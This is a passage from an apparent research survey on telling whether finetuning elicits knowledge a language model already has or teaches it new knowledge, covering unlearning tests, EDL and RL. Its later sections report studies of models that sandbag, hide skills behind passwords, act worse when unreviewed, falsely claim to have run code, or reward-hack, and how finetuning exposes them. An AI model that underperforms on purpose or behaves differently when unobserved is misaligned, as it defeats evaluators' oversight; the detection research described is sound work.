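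A low score can also come from a broken model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), unlearning damaged three Llama models so badly that they recovered at most about one percentage point. Another badly damaged model, based on Zephyr-7B, gained about 17 points on the forgotten questions, while its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55%. Retraining seems to have repaired that model's ability to answer questions of any kind. Experimenters should therefore also measure an unrelated ability before and after finetuning.

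### Using held-out facts with a downstream task

In the unlearning test, the model trains on the same task that it is later tested on. For the downstream-task test, the experimenter finetunes M on task B using the facts in T, then scores it on B using only the held-out facts in V. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) used a similar split in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They trained small models on invented biographies and on questions about only half of the people in them. The models then answered about 80% of questions about the other half.

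Suppose task A is to give the year of a historical event, and task B is to say whether that year was odd or even. Knowing only that an event happened in the 1950s doesn't help with B, and web pages rarely mention whether a year was odd or even. The experimenter takes 400 events, splits them at random into two sets of 200, and finetunes M on T, with "odd" or "even" as the answers and no years given. The comparison model in the table has never seen the dates and gets the same finetuning. All the scores are invented.

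| Invented scores | B on T | B on V | A on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, before finetuning | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| M1, after finetuning | 99% | 80% | 30% |
| Comparison model, after finetuning | 99% | 51% | 0% |

Only the 80% on V counts as evidence, because a model could score 99% on T by memorising its 200 one-word answers. Suppose M1 knows whether the year is odd or even for a fraction k of the events and guesses the rest. Then 0.80 = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 0.6. With 200 events, a model that only guessed would score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of cases, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the 80%.

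M1 therefore has usable information about roughly 60% of the held-out years, though it can state only 30% of them. Since those events were not in the finetuning data, the information was already in M. The earlier example with three-digit sums could not support this conclusion.

Knowing that a year is even isn't the same as knowing the year. The experimenter could add another downstream task, such as giving the sum of the year's last two digits. For an event in 1956, the correct answers to both tasks leave only 1938, 1956, 1974 and 1992 as possible years in the twentieth century.

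The events also have to be independent for task B. American presidential elections, Summer Olympics and men's football World Cups normally fall in even years. If T includes a dozen elections, all labelled "even", M1 can learn to answer "even" for every election in V without knowing when any of them took place. The simplest solution is to leave such events out.

### Comparison models that never had the knowledge

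A comparison model can expose this kind of leak. If it improves on V after the same finetuning, either T or the questions themselves reveal something about V. Deeb and Roger ran this check by retraining a model that had never seen the random birthdays. Its best score on V, across several learning rates and six passes through the data, was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. Choosing the best result would by itself tend to raise a guesser's score by a few points, so the birthdays appear to be independent.

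Feng and colleagues got a worse result for TOFU, a popular unlearning dataset about 200 fictitious authors. They finetuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about the authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions improved significantly, though it could not have known the answers beforehand. They attribute the improvement to patterns that the questions share. TOFU has ten questions about each author, so the training questions may also have revealed something about authors in the test set, unless the split kept each author's questions together. Either way, anyone testing an unlearned model on these questions could have mistaken the improvement for recovered knowledge.

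For real facts, there is often no suitable comparison model. The ideal one would be the same model trained from scratch without the facts, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that this is computationally infeasible for modern language models. Deeb and Roger report the check only for Random Birthdays, so we have only their judgment that the events in Years are independent. An older model can be used if its training data predates the facts, as with Phi-1.5, but it may also be worse at learning from T.

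### Shuffled answers

Researchers met the same problem some years earlier with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal activity. If a probe is accurate, the information may have been in the model, or the probe may have learned the task itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also testing a probe on a control task whose answers the language model could not already know. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, so a probe could do well only by memorising the labels. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, while a more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes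 did almost equally well on the real task, but the complex probe's score is much weaker evidence about the language model, because that probe could learn nearly anything.

In the example with years, the equivalent is to shuffle the words "odd" and "even" among the events in T and finetune another copy of M. This copy gets the same practice with the format as M1 but no useful information about the dates. If it does as well on V as M1, M1's score is no evidence of knowledge. If M's replies were too unclear to score before finetuning, the shuffled copy's score also shows how much of the improvement comes from learning to answer with one of the two words.

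A more careful shuffle can rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes that predict success from a model's internal states. Success is more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One of the controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position unchanged. With historical events, the experimenter could shuffle answers only within each kind of event. Every election would still be labeled "even", so the control model could still learn the rule about elections. If M1 scores higher than this control, the difference must come from something other than that rule.

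Shuffled labels are still a rough guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control is a different kind of task from the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same label in the control, which rewards memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one. The control score therefore also reflects the language model, so subtracting it does not cleanly isolate what the probe learned.

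### Learning curves with something to compare them to

In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) finetuned the output layers of several language models on increasing amounts of data, usually 62 to 4,000 examples, and compared each learning curve with those of controls. These controls provided the kind of baseline that relearning time lacks. In one task, the model read the ages of two people and filled in a blank with "younger" or "older". The training examples used ages 43 to 120, and the test used ages 15 to 38.

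Before finetuning, two early language models, RoBERTa-large and a version of BERT, were right 98% and 70% of the time. With enough examples, both reached 100%. A baseline with ready-made word vectors but no further pretraining started at chance and reached 79%. Someone who saw only that final score might have credited it to pretraining rather than finetuning.

Talmor and colleagues also removed nearly all the words, leaving "24", a blank and "55", and replaced the two answers with "blah" and "ya". RoBERTa-large fell to chance, so it had relied on its knowledge of language. BERT lost only about 15 points on average, which suggests that it had learned part of the task during finetuning.

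With these controls, an experimenter can say that M needed 60 examples where a control needed 4,000. The difference shows that pretraining helped. But a model with no pretraining also lacks English and general knowledge, so pretraining may have helped M without giving it the particular knowledge in task A.

### Why skills are harder than facts

The held-out design works only if T gives no information about V. This is possible with facts, as in Random Birthdays, where knowing that Aidan Li was born in 1965 doesn't help predict when Alla Nelles was born. But the parts of a skill are seldom independent. Someone who has learned that 7 + 7 is 14 and 8 + 8 is 16 can make a good guess at 7 + 8.

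Suppose an experimenter finetunes M on three-digit sums after removing every sum in which a 7 and an 8 share a column. If M1 then handles 7 + 8 correctly, M may already have known the answer, or M1 may have worked it out from neighbouring sums. Holding out more pairs doesn't solve this, because a model that learns the general rule during finetuning can apply it to all of them. The same problem appears in the age task, where the baseline was trained only on ages of 43 and over yet reached 79% on ages of 38 and under. Its word vectors may have contained some information about the size of numbers, but it still had to learn from the examples how to use that information.

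Deeb and Roger had this problem when they prepared their cybersecurity questions. Some were about which arguments would make a piece of code return a particular value. They removed these because practice on one could help with others. Their filter, which also removed near-duplicates, cut the set from 3,260 questions to 785, though most of the discarded questions would have been fine. They say their test does not cover the unlearning of capabilities such as coding, because coding is hard to divide into sets that don't leak into each other.

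A task B that depends on particular facts is therefore better whenever the question allows it. For a skill, comparison models and learning curves are still useful, but they show only that M learned faster than something else did. To conclude that M already had the skill, the experimenter also needs to know how much M could have learned from the examples. Excess description length is meant to measure this amount in bits.

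## How little training is little enough to count as revealing?

When Barnes proposed the before-and-after comparison, she wanted the finetuning to be minimal but couldn't define "minimal". The number of examples is an obvious but poor measure because examples differ in how much information they contain. One may be a single word and another a worked solution of several pages, and a hundred copies of the same sum contain no more information than one. How much a model can learn from a dataset also depends on the model, because one model may already predict an example well while another predicts it poorly.

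*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure that takes the model into account. Excess description length (EDL) estimates how many bits of generalizable information a model absorbs from its finetuning data. An experimenter can calculate it from the losses recorded during training and in a final test.

### Calculating EDL

For each training question, the model gives some probability p to the correct answer. Its loss on that question is −log₂ p. This is 1 bit if p is a half, 3 bits if p is an eighth, and close to zero if the model is nearly certain of the correct answer. The calculation has four steps:

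1. Just before the model trains on each example, record its loss on that example.
2. Add up these losses over all n examples. If the training goes through the data several times, count only the first pass.
3. When the training ends, measure the model's average loss on new questions of the same kind.
4. Multiply that average by n and subtract the result from the total in step 2.

In symbols,

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

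where ℓ is the loss, xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th question and answer, θᵢ₋₁ are the weights after the first i − 1 examples, θ* are the final weights, and L_test is the average loss on new questions.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with Alice and Bob, who both have a copy of M and the training questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, in a code that uses shorter messages for answers the model gives higher probability, and after each one they both train their copies in the same way. The total length of her messages is the sum in step 2. Bob ends up with the finetuned model without Alice sending any weights. Some questions are hard even for the finetuned model, so their answers would still take bits to send. The subtraction removes those bits and leaves what the model absorbed.

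Suppose a model is finetuned on 1,000 examples and its final test loss is 0.2 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 87% for the correct answer. If the loss starts at 3 bits and drops to 0.2 after one example, the losses add up to 3 + 999 × 0.2 = 202.8 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 gives an EDL of 2.8 bits. If a second model's loss falls in a straight line from 3 to 0.2 bits over all 1,000 examples, it averages 1.6 bits, and the EDL is 1,600 − 200 = 1,400 bits. The second model absorbed 500 times as much information as the first from the same number of examples, though both reached the same final loss.

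| Invented course of the loss, from 3 bits to 0.2 | Sum of losses | EDL |
|---|---|---|
| Drops after one example | 202.8 bits | 2.8 bits |
| Drops after one batch of 32 examples | 289.6 bits | 89.6 bits |
| Falls in a straight line over 100 examples, then stays level | about 340 bits | about 140 bits |
| Falls in a straight line over 1,000 examples | about 1,600 bits | about 1,400 bits |

The row with the batch shows a practical problem. Training software usually updates the weights after a batch of examples, not after each one. If the batch has 32 examples, M's loss is 3 bits on each of them before the first update, and the EDL is 89.6 bits even if one example would have been enough. A low learning rate, which makes each update smaller, can also raise the EDL. Donoway and colleagues accept that EDL depends on the training algorithm, because some algorithms extract information more efficiently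 than others, and they advise keeping the algorithm fixed when comparing values. An EDL of 90 bits is therefore hard to interpret without another model's EDL under the same training.

Small values are also hard to measure. The random error in EDL grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples. If losses on individual questions typically vary by half a bit and the test set also has 1,000 questions, the error in the example is about 22 bits. One run is easily enough to distinguish 2.8 bits from 1,400, but not from zero. Stopping after ten examples would be better, because the fast learner's EDL is still 2.8 bits but the error is only about 1.6. Repeating the experiment with different examples would also help.

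### Why a few bits can make a large difference

Donoway and colleagues show what EDL captures using several toy problems simple enough to solve on paper. In one, the labels are random. A model may memorise all the training labels, but that doesn't help it with new questions, so EDL is about zero. Their experiments with shuffled labels gave the same result. However, EDL would also be about zero for a model that could already do the task perfectly, so experimenters have to report the improvement in score alongside EDL.

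In another toy model, a single example settles which rule applies. Suppose M could respond to a question in eight equally likely ways, only one of which gives the answer in the first training example. M gives that answer a probability of one eighth, so its loss on the example is 3 bits, and from then on it responds in the right way. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses, and one example shows which kind the experimenter wants. If the eight ways usually give different answers, M's loss on every later question is about 3 bits lower than it would have been without training, so a very small EDL goes with a large improvement.

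At one point they overstate this argument by writing that the mutual information between a label and the rule can be large even when the label's entropy, its average information content, is small. That is impossible, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either quantity. A single yes-or-no label can carry 3 bits if it is surprising enough, but the average can't be more than 1 bit. Picking out one of eight equally likely rules from yes-or-no labels therefore takes at least three examples on average. That is still very few, so the argument holds.

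When finetuning teaches a task with many separate parts, EDL per example should rise before it falls. For example, a model that knows none of the 100 one-digit sums might have to learn each one separately, saving 3 bits whenever a sum it has learned comes up again. By Donoway and colleagues' formula, its EDL after ten examples would be only about 0.14 bits per example, because those ten sums rarely appear in the test. The figure would rise to about 0.9 bits at 179 examples and fall to 0.3 at 1,000, when most examples repeat sums the model has already learned. Total EDL would level off at 300 bits, or 3 bits for each sum.

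Donoway and colleagues derive two signatures from cases like these, one for elicitation and one for teaching. In elicitation, EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows, and total EDL is small relative to the improvement. In teaching, EDL per example may rise at first, and total EDL is large. They report that the signatures hold for arithmetic and reasoning tasks in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple stories. *Bits That Count* (2026) adds reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that in many cases a few bits in one example are enough to elicit a large part of what a model can do.

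Learning the answer format can make teaching look like elicitation if the experiment stops too early. A model that has to write "The answer is 15" learns the first three words almost at once, whether or not it can add. In a teaching experiment, EDL per example may therefore drop while the model learns the format and rise only later, when it begins to learn the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself, in this case "15".

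If the held-out facts are independent of the training facts, an EDL above zero is evidence of elicitation, and the experimenter doesn't have to decide how many bits are too many. In the earlier example with odd and even years, a model that has never seen the dates can learn to answer "odd" or "even", but after that its loss on new events stays at 1 bit and its EDL at about zero, however long it trains. M's EDL is above zero because practice on some events makes it better at the rest. The experimenter still has to set a limit on bits when testing skills, because the parts of a skill are seldom independent.

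### Teaching task A first

The experiment most relevant to the downstream-task test changes what the model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues taught models a component skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then finetuned them on a target task that uses it. They report that teaching the skill first turned the target task from a teaching task into an elicitation task and reduced the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The component skill corresponds to task A and the target task to task B. Because the experimenters taught the model A, they know it has A, and they can see how that affects how much it needs to absorb to do B.

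The result is more useful than a comparison between two unrelated models, which may differ in much besides the component skill A. But its relevance depends on how close A is to the target task B. If they differ only in notation, a model that has learned A has already learned nearly all of B, so a much lower threshold is expected. The result would be more impressive if B also required another skill, such as carrying in three-digit sums.

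An experimenter could use the same method on a model whose knowledge is in question. They would teach A directly to one of two copies of M, finetune both copies on B in the same way, and compare their EDLs.

| Invented EDL on three-digit sums (task B) | M as it is | M after lessons in one-digit sums (task A) |
|---|---|---|
| Result 1 | 1,400 bits | 60 bits |
| Result 2 | 75 bits | 70 bits |

If the lessons lower EDL from 1,400 bits to 60, M probably lacked one-digit addition, or at least couldn't use it for the longer sums. If EDL is 75 bits without the lessons and 70 with them, the lessons added almost nothing that the longer sums needed. M may already have had one-digit addition, or it may do the longer sums without it. To tell which, the experimenter has to look at how M does the longer sums, for example by disabling one-digit addition inside the network.

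Work on facts also suggests that earlier knowledge makes finetuning faster. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, studied entries in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing what genes do. Latent knowledge predicted how fast a model learned the entries during finetuning, and also its limited success on entries outside the training data. But finetuning also made the model lose correct answers it had previously given, more often for entries it did not train on. Long training on B could therefore lower M1's score on A by erasing knowledge, which is another reason to keep the training short.

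### Training very few weights

An experimenter can limit how much of the model may change instead of limiting the examples. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway, Joren and others trained only a small, randomly chosen subset of the weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully finetuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across different tasks and model families, the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained weights increased.

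A hundred 32-bit weights can store at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 letters of plain text. That is too little to teach a model a large body of facts, but not necessarily too little to teach it one-digit addition. A one-digit sum has 19 possible answers, from 0 to 18, so a table of all 100 sums takes up no more than about 425 bits. Training is unlikely to use the weights' full capacity, so 100 weights probably can't hold the table either, but the storage limit alone doesn't rule it out.

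Some of the recovered half of the gap may also come from better formatting rather than hidden knowledge. If M scored badly partly because it wrote explanations where the test required a single letter, training a handful of weights could correct that without revealing any further knowledge. Training so few weights limits how much can be written into the model, but the experimenter may still use thousands of examples to find the best values for them.

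Many experimenters finetune with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. Donoway and colleagues found that an adapter falls behind full finetuning when the task requires it to store too much information for its size. This happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable weight in elicitation, and at more than about 1 bit per weight in teaching. For an adapter with 10,000 weights, that is about 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation and more than about 10,000 for teaching. They describe these thresholds as observations and leave their theoretical basis open.

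These thresholds would not work as a definition of elicitation. If someone finetunes all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model and the EDL is 1,400 bits, that is less than a millionth of a bit per weight. This is far below either threshold, but the training may still have taught the model everything it needed.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows why no fixed fraction of the weights can serve as the threshold. The researchers gave five versions of Qwen3-8B a bad habit, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the replies. Each version had a control without the habit, and ten attempts to trick the models into revealing it failed to distinguish them from their controls. The researchers then finetuned all ten models on 450 blatant examples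 of the habits, updating only a random part of the trainable weights. When they updated 5% of these weights, each model with a hidden habit showed it more strongly than its control did. Neither model learned anything when they updated too few weights, and both learned the habit when they updated too many.

The most useful range was 3% to 10% for most of the habits but 10% to 50% for laziness, which meant leaving a task unfinished. Results differ even for a single behaviour in Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations. In one comparison it needed 15% to 25% of the adapter's weights to show distress as strongly as with full training, but in another 5% was enough. Kane and colleagues deal with this variation by testing several fractions and looking for a difference from a control. When they trained 5% of the adapter for a larger Qwen model, one of the model's known faults,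 claiming to have run code that it hadn't, reached 64% of its fully trained level. Angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had found no sign of, reached 0%.

These are habits rather than capabilities, since the controls could presumably leave out a warning too but tended not to. The method may work less well when one model lacks an ability altogether, and Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it gives false positives or false negatives. Still, Barnes's problem with "minimal" looks more manageable if the amount of training only has to be small enough for a suitable control to fail.

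### Training without the correct answers

Another way to find out how much finetuning taught a model is to finetune it without the correct answers. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes a method that uses a model's own predictions as the examples for its next attempt and makes those predictions logically consistent with each other. Repeated finetuning with this method closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the model before finetuning and one finetuned on correct answers. The correct answers can't have taught the model much if it did almost as well without them.

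That result used about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, the advantage of finetuning on correct answers grew, probably because the larger dataset taught the model something new. An experimenter could set a limit for a particular model and task by increasing the amount of data until correct answers begin to give a clear advantage. Below that point, most of the improvement probably comes from elicitation.

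This method depends on the model's initial predictions being good enough to build on. The tasks had objective answers and roughly balanced training sets, and no other feature of the questions stood out more than the truth. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* warns that such methods do significantly worse in more realistic settings, and that leakage may explain some of the success on the TruthfulQA dataset. When the method fails, the experimenter can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the method started from poor predictions.

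*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* finetunes models of different sizes on the same 29 reasoning traces, which are written-out solutions from the model DeepSeek R1. This brought out substantial reasoning performance in the version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse. So the traces alone aren't enough to teach every model to reason. But a larger model may learn faster from the same traces, and 29 traces may contain a great deal of text.

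The smaller models' loss on new examples improved even though their reasoning scores hardly did. They may have become better at predicting the style of the traces without becoming better at solving the problems. EDL is based entirely on loss, so an experimenter who calculated it over the whole text of such traces could find that a model had absorbed many bits while gaining almost no ability to solve the problems.

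### Reinforcement learning from one question

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own attempts, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Wang, Yang and colleagues reduced the training data for reasoning to a single example in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully selected maths problem significantly improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem designed to combine several subjects produced larger gains.

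An ordinary maths problem can't teach a model much chemistry, so the chemical knowledge behind the improvement was almost certainly already in the model. The training probably changed how the model works through problems. But one problem may carry more information than it seems to, because picking it from 1,000 candidates for its effect on the test adds about 10 bits of information about the test.

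The improvement may also come from memory. If the test questions appeared in the pretraining data, reinforcement learning may bring out memorised answers instead of an ability to work them out. This would still be elicitation, but it would not be evidence that the model had a particular skill. The usual remedy is to test on new questions, preferably written after the model's training data was collected. An experimenter could also train another copy with random rewards. If that copy improved as much as the others, the improvement could not have come from information about which answers were right.

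EDL doesn't settle how little training is enough, because Donoway and colleagues define it for supervised finetuning, where the training data contains the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, there may be no fixed answer for the model to predict, but one could instead count the information in the rewards. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit per attempt. If the model trains on a single question, all the rewards together contain no more information than the question and the rule for marking it, however many attempts the model makes.

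Even a very small amount of outside information can create a new ability. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a program that starts with only the rules can become a very strong player by playing against itself. It gains this ability through computation, by trying moves and learning from the results. A long run of reinforcement learning on one problem could do something similar on a smaller scale, so the experimenter has to report how many attempts the model made as well as how many problems it trained on.

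### Could the model already give the answer?

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose a criterion for both supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within limited budgets for sampling, search and training. They call training elicitation if it makes these behaviours more frequent, and creation if it adds new behaviours to the set. Creation includes teaching, but also cases where a model develops abilities through its own search, as the chess program did.

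They describe this set as a landscape. The model reliably produces behaviours in a "basin". Behaviours in a "tail" are rare but turn up if someone samples enough answers. Others lie behind a "barrier", because the model would have to complete a series of unlikely steps to reach them, as in a long proof. Beyond these are behaviours that the model cannot reach without new information or tools.

Rare behaviours explain how training can cause a dramatic improvement without teaching anything. Many forms of reinforcement learning include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With this penalty, the best possible result of the training is

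new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose M gives a correct solution once in 1,000 attempts, a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0, and β is 0.1. The training then multiplies the odds of a correct solution by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the success rate goes from 0.1% to about 96%. Someone who sampled M only once would think that the training had created the ability.

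The remedy is to sample M many times before finetuning it. If M succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success. Codex's higher success rate with 100 samples is evidence of this kind. Repeated sampling works well for programs and proofs, which a model is very unlikely to get right by luck. It is useless for one-digit sums, because a model that picked numbers from 0 to 18 at random would almost certainly write 15 at least once in 100 attempts at 7 + 8.

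Li and Liu's criterion has a problem similar to the one with "minimal", because someone has to decide how many attempts to allow. A large company can find a behaviour that appears once in a million attempts, but a student can't. Li and Liu say that accessible support depends on the budget, and they don't claim that it has a single correct estimate. Their paper is a conceptual argument with no experiments.

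Knowledge that a model has but doesn't state poses a more serious difficulty. Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo models to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. If sampling almost never produced the word, a criterion based on sampling alone would class it as out of reach. Finetuning the model to say the word would then count as creation, although the word was clearly in the weights. Li and Liu could reply that their budgets include some training as well as sampling, but then the experimenter has to decide how much training to allow, which is the question the criterion was supposed to answer. EDL handles this case better, since a few bits of finetuning might be enough to make the model write its word.

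### What a low or high EDL leaves open

A low EDL on task B is evidence that M already had most of what B requires, but not that it had A. A few bits may be enough to bring out a shortcut, such as associating Scarlett Johansson with the United States, in a model that hasn't learned when she was born. Donoway and colleagues stress that EDL measures improvement in prediction, not understanding, so it can't distinguish a model that works out the answer from one that exploits a pattern in the questions.

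Total EDL can also be low even when finetuning has taught the model something. In another of their toy models, a rule applies to only a small share of the questions, and learning it affects EDL in proportion to that share. If 1% of three-digit sums require passing a carry across two columns, and learning to do this saves 3 bits each time, it contributes at most 30 bits over 1,000 examples. The experimenter might overlook those 30 bits in the total, but if task A is passing such a carry, finetuning taught the very ability being tested for. It is safer to calculate EDL separately for the questions that require A.

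A high EDL is weak evidence that M lacked A. M may have had to learn something else that B requires, such as carrying, and the bits for that count towards the total. The finetuning may also have been inefficient. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises the possibility that supervised finetuning needs too many examples to bring out some capabilities, and that a model may do better with strategies unlike those in human demonstrations. If M can already add by its own method, but the finetuning data makes it write out the school method step by step, the EDL partly measures how much M had to learn to write out that method.

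For a skill, the most informative result is a low EDL on the questions that require A, along with a much higher EDL when a similar model known to lack A gets the same training. This comparison still depends on an assumption about how M would respond to finetuning if it had the knowledge but had learned to hide it. An experimenter can check that assumption only on models whose hidden knowledge is already known.

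## Does finetuning find knowledge that is known to be there?

To find out how reliable finetuning is, researchers hide a skill in a model on purpose and see whether finetuning brings it back. They know how the model scores when it hides the skill and when it doesn't, so they can measure how much came back:

share recovered = (score after finetuning − score while hiding) ÷ (full score − score while hiding)

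A share of 0 means that the finetuning recovered none of the skill, and a share of 1 means that it recovered all of it. If the share is well above 1, the finetuning probably also did something else, such as teaching the model.

### Skills hidden behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion weights to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Finetuning fully recovers the hidden ability if the model then scores as well without the password as it did with it.

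The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise. A letter chosen from four equally likely options carries only 2 bits, and it does little to bring out the skill if the weak model would have chosen the same letter.

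The exception was explaining mistakes in code, where scores stayed well below the full score no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. The model probably couldn't imitate those demonstrations closely. When the demonstrations came from the strong model it had learned to imitate, scores on every task came very close to the full score, but someone looking for an unknown skill has no such demonstrations.

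Finetuning on one hidden skill often restored others. When a model's coding and maths skills were both hidden, finetuning on one usually restored both, even when each had its own password. Finetuning on one exam subject restored others less consistently.

If finetuning on B also unlocks A, this helps the before-and-after comparison but can mislead anyone who relies only on the within-model comparison. M1 then does well on both A and B and shows no gap between them, although M performed below its ability on A.

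Password locks may be unusually easy to break. The locked model was already imitating a weak model, yet finetuning it on the weak model's answers slightly raised its scores on two of the four tasks. The researchers also worried that finetuning had hidden the skills only superficially, so they trained tiny models from scratch on a toy task, with some of the skills locked from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models locked by finetuning, though the number was still small.

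### Recovering a skill without good demonstrations

People can't easily write good demonstrations of something the model does better than they do, so Greenblatt and colleagues finetuned the locked models on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked models then did better than Llama 7B but often scored far below their full ability, and more demonstrations didn't bring them up to it.

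They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers. This recovered most of the performance on code and on explaining mistakes if the locked model's first attempts were good enough. It did worse on maths, where the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely found a correct solution.

Reinforcement learning can't reward an answer the model never produces. One of the methods sampled 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in total. If each answer had a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, the chance of getting at least one correct answer would be only about 3%.

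*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a follow-up from 2026, combines the two methods. The researchers trained a model to give wrong answers on purpose in maths, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Finetuning on weak demonstrations stopped this, and reinforcement learning then restored its full performance. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led to reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, the model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the supervisors were the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

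The summary from MATS, a research programme involved in the study, adds two limits. Finetuning alone was not enough when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. The combined method worked only if the model couldn't distinguish training from later use, since a model that could might do well in training and go back to wrong answers afterwards. An experimenter should therefore test M1 on prompts that don't look like the finetuning data.

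### When some of the models have nothing to hide

A method that recovers hidden skills may also improve models with no hidden skills. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute that tested for this. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were based on a Llama model with 70 billion weights and simulated sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose to influence what follows from it. They imitated a Llama model with 8 billion weights unless the prompt contained a particular cue, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on cybersecurity puzzles. The other three did not sandbag, though two had odd habits meant to make them look suspicious.

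The other team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an honest one. The team probably exaggerated some estimates to meet these thresholds.

| Model | What it was hiding | Estimate before the team could finetune | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Skills on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
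| Oak | Skill at cybersecurity puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Nothing | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Nothing | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Nothing | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team could read transcripts, change prompts and examine internal activity. It got only Oak right, and it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. In the second phase, the team could also finetune. For each test, it trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model and kept the version with the largest gain. This exposed Cedar, whose scores rose above those it reached with the cue.

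The team had no time to finetune Oak on a cybersecurity puzzle, so it finetuned Oak on other tests, saw no improvement on the puzzles and mistakenly lowered its estimate. Oak wasn't hiding anything on those other tests, so training on them did nothing to stop it hiding its skill at puzzles. The downstream-task test could fail in the same way if a model withholds A but does B openly.

After the contest, Taylor and colleagues found that finetuning on one demonstration of a puzzle raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, about 2.7 times the 13-point gain from the cue. Either the finetuning did more than unlock hidden ability, or the cue didn't unlock all of it. The size of a gain is therefore a poor measure of how much ability was hidden.

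Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions. A small honest model that the team used for comparison gained 10 points on a reasoning test after a single demonstration, and it gained just as much from a demonstration of coding.

Most models came close to a perfect score at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration. The computer opponent always made the same replies, so a model could succeed by copying the moves in the demonstration. The experimenter could have caught this by testing the models against an opponent that played differently.

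Keeping the best of several finetuned versions can also exaggerate gains. Suppose a model answers half of 100 questions correctly, so its score has a standard error of 5 points. If finetuning changes nothing and the experimenter tests ten versions with independent errors, the best will on average look almost 8 points better than it is. In practice the versions would share many errors, which would make the effect smaller. The usual solution is to choose the version using one set of questions and report its score on another.

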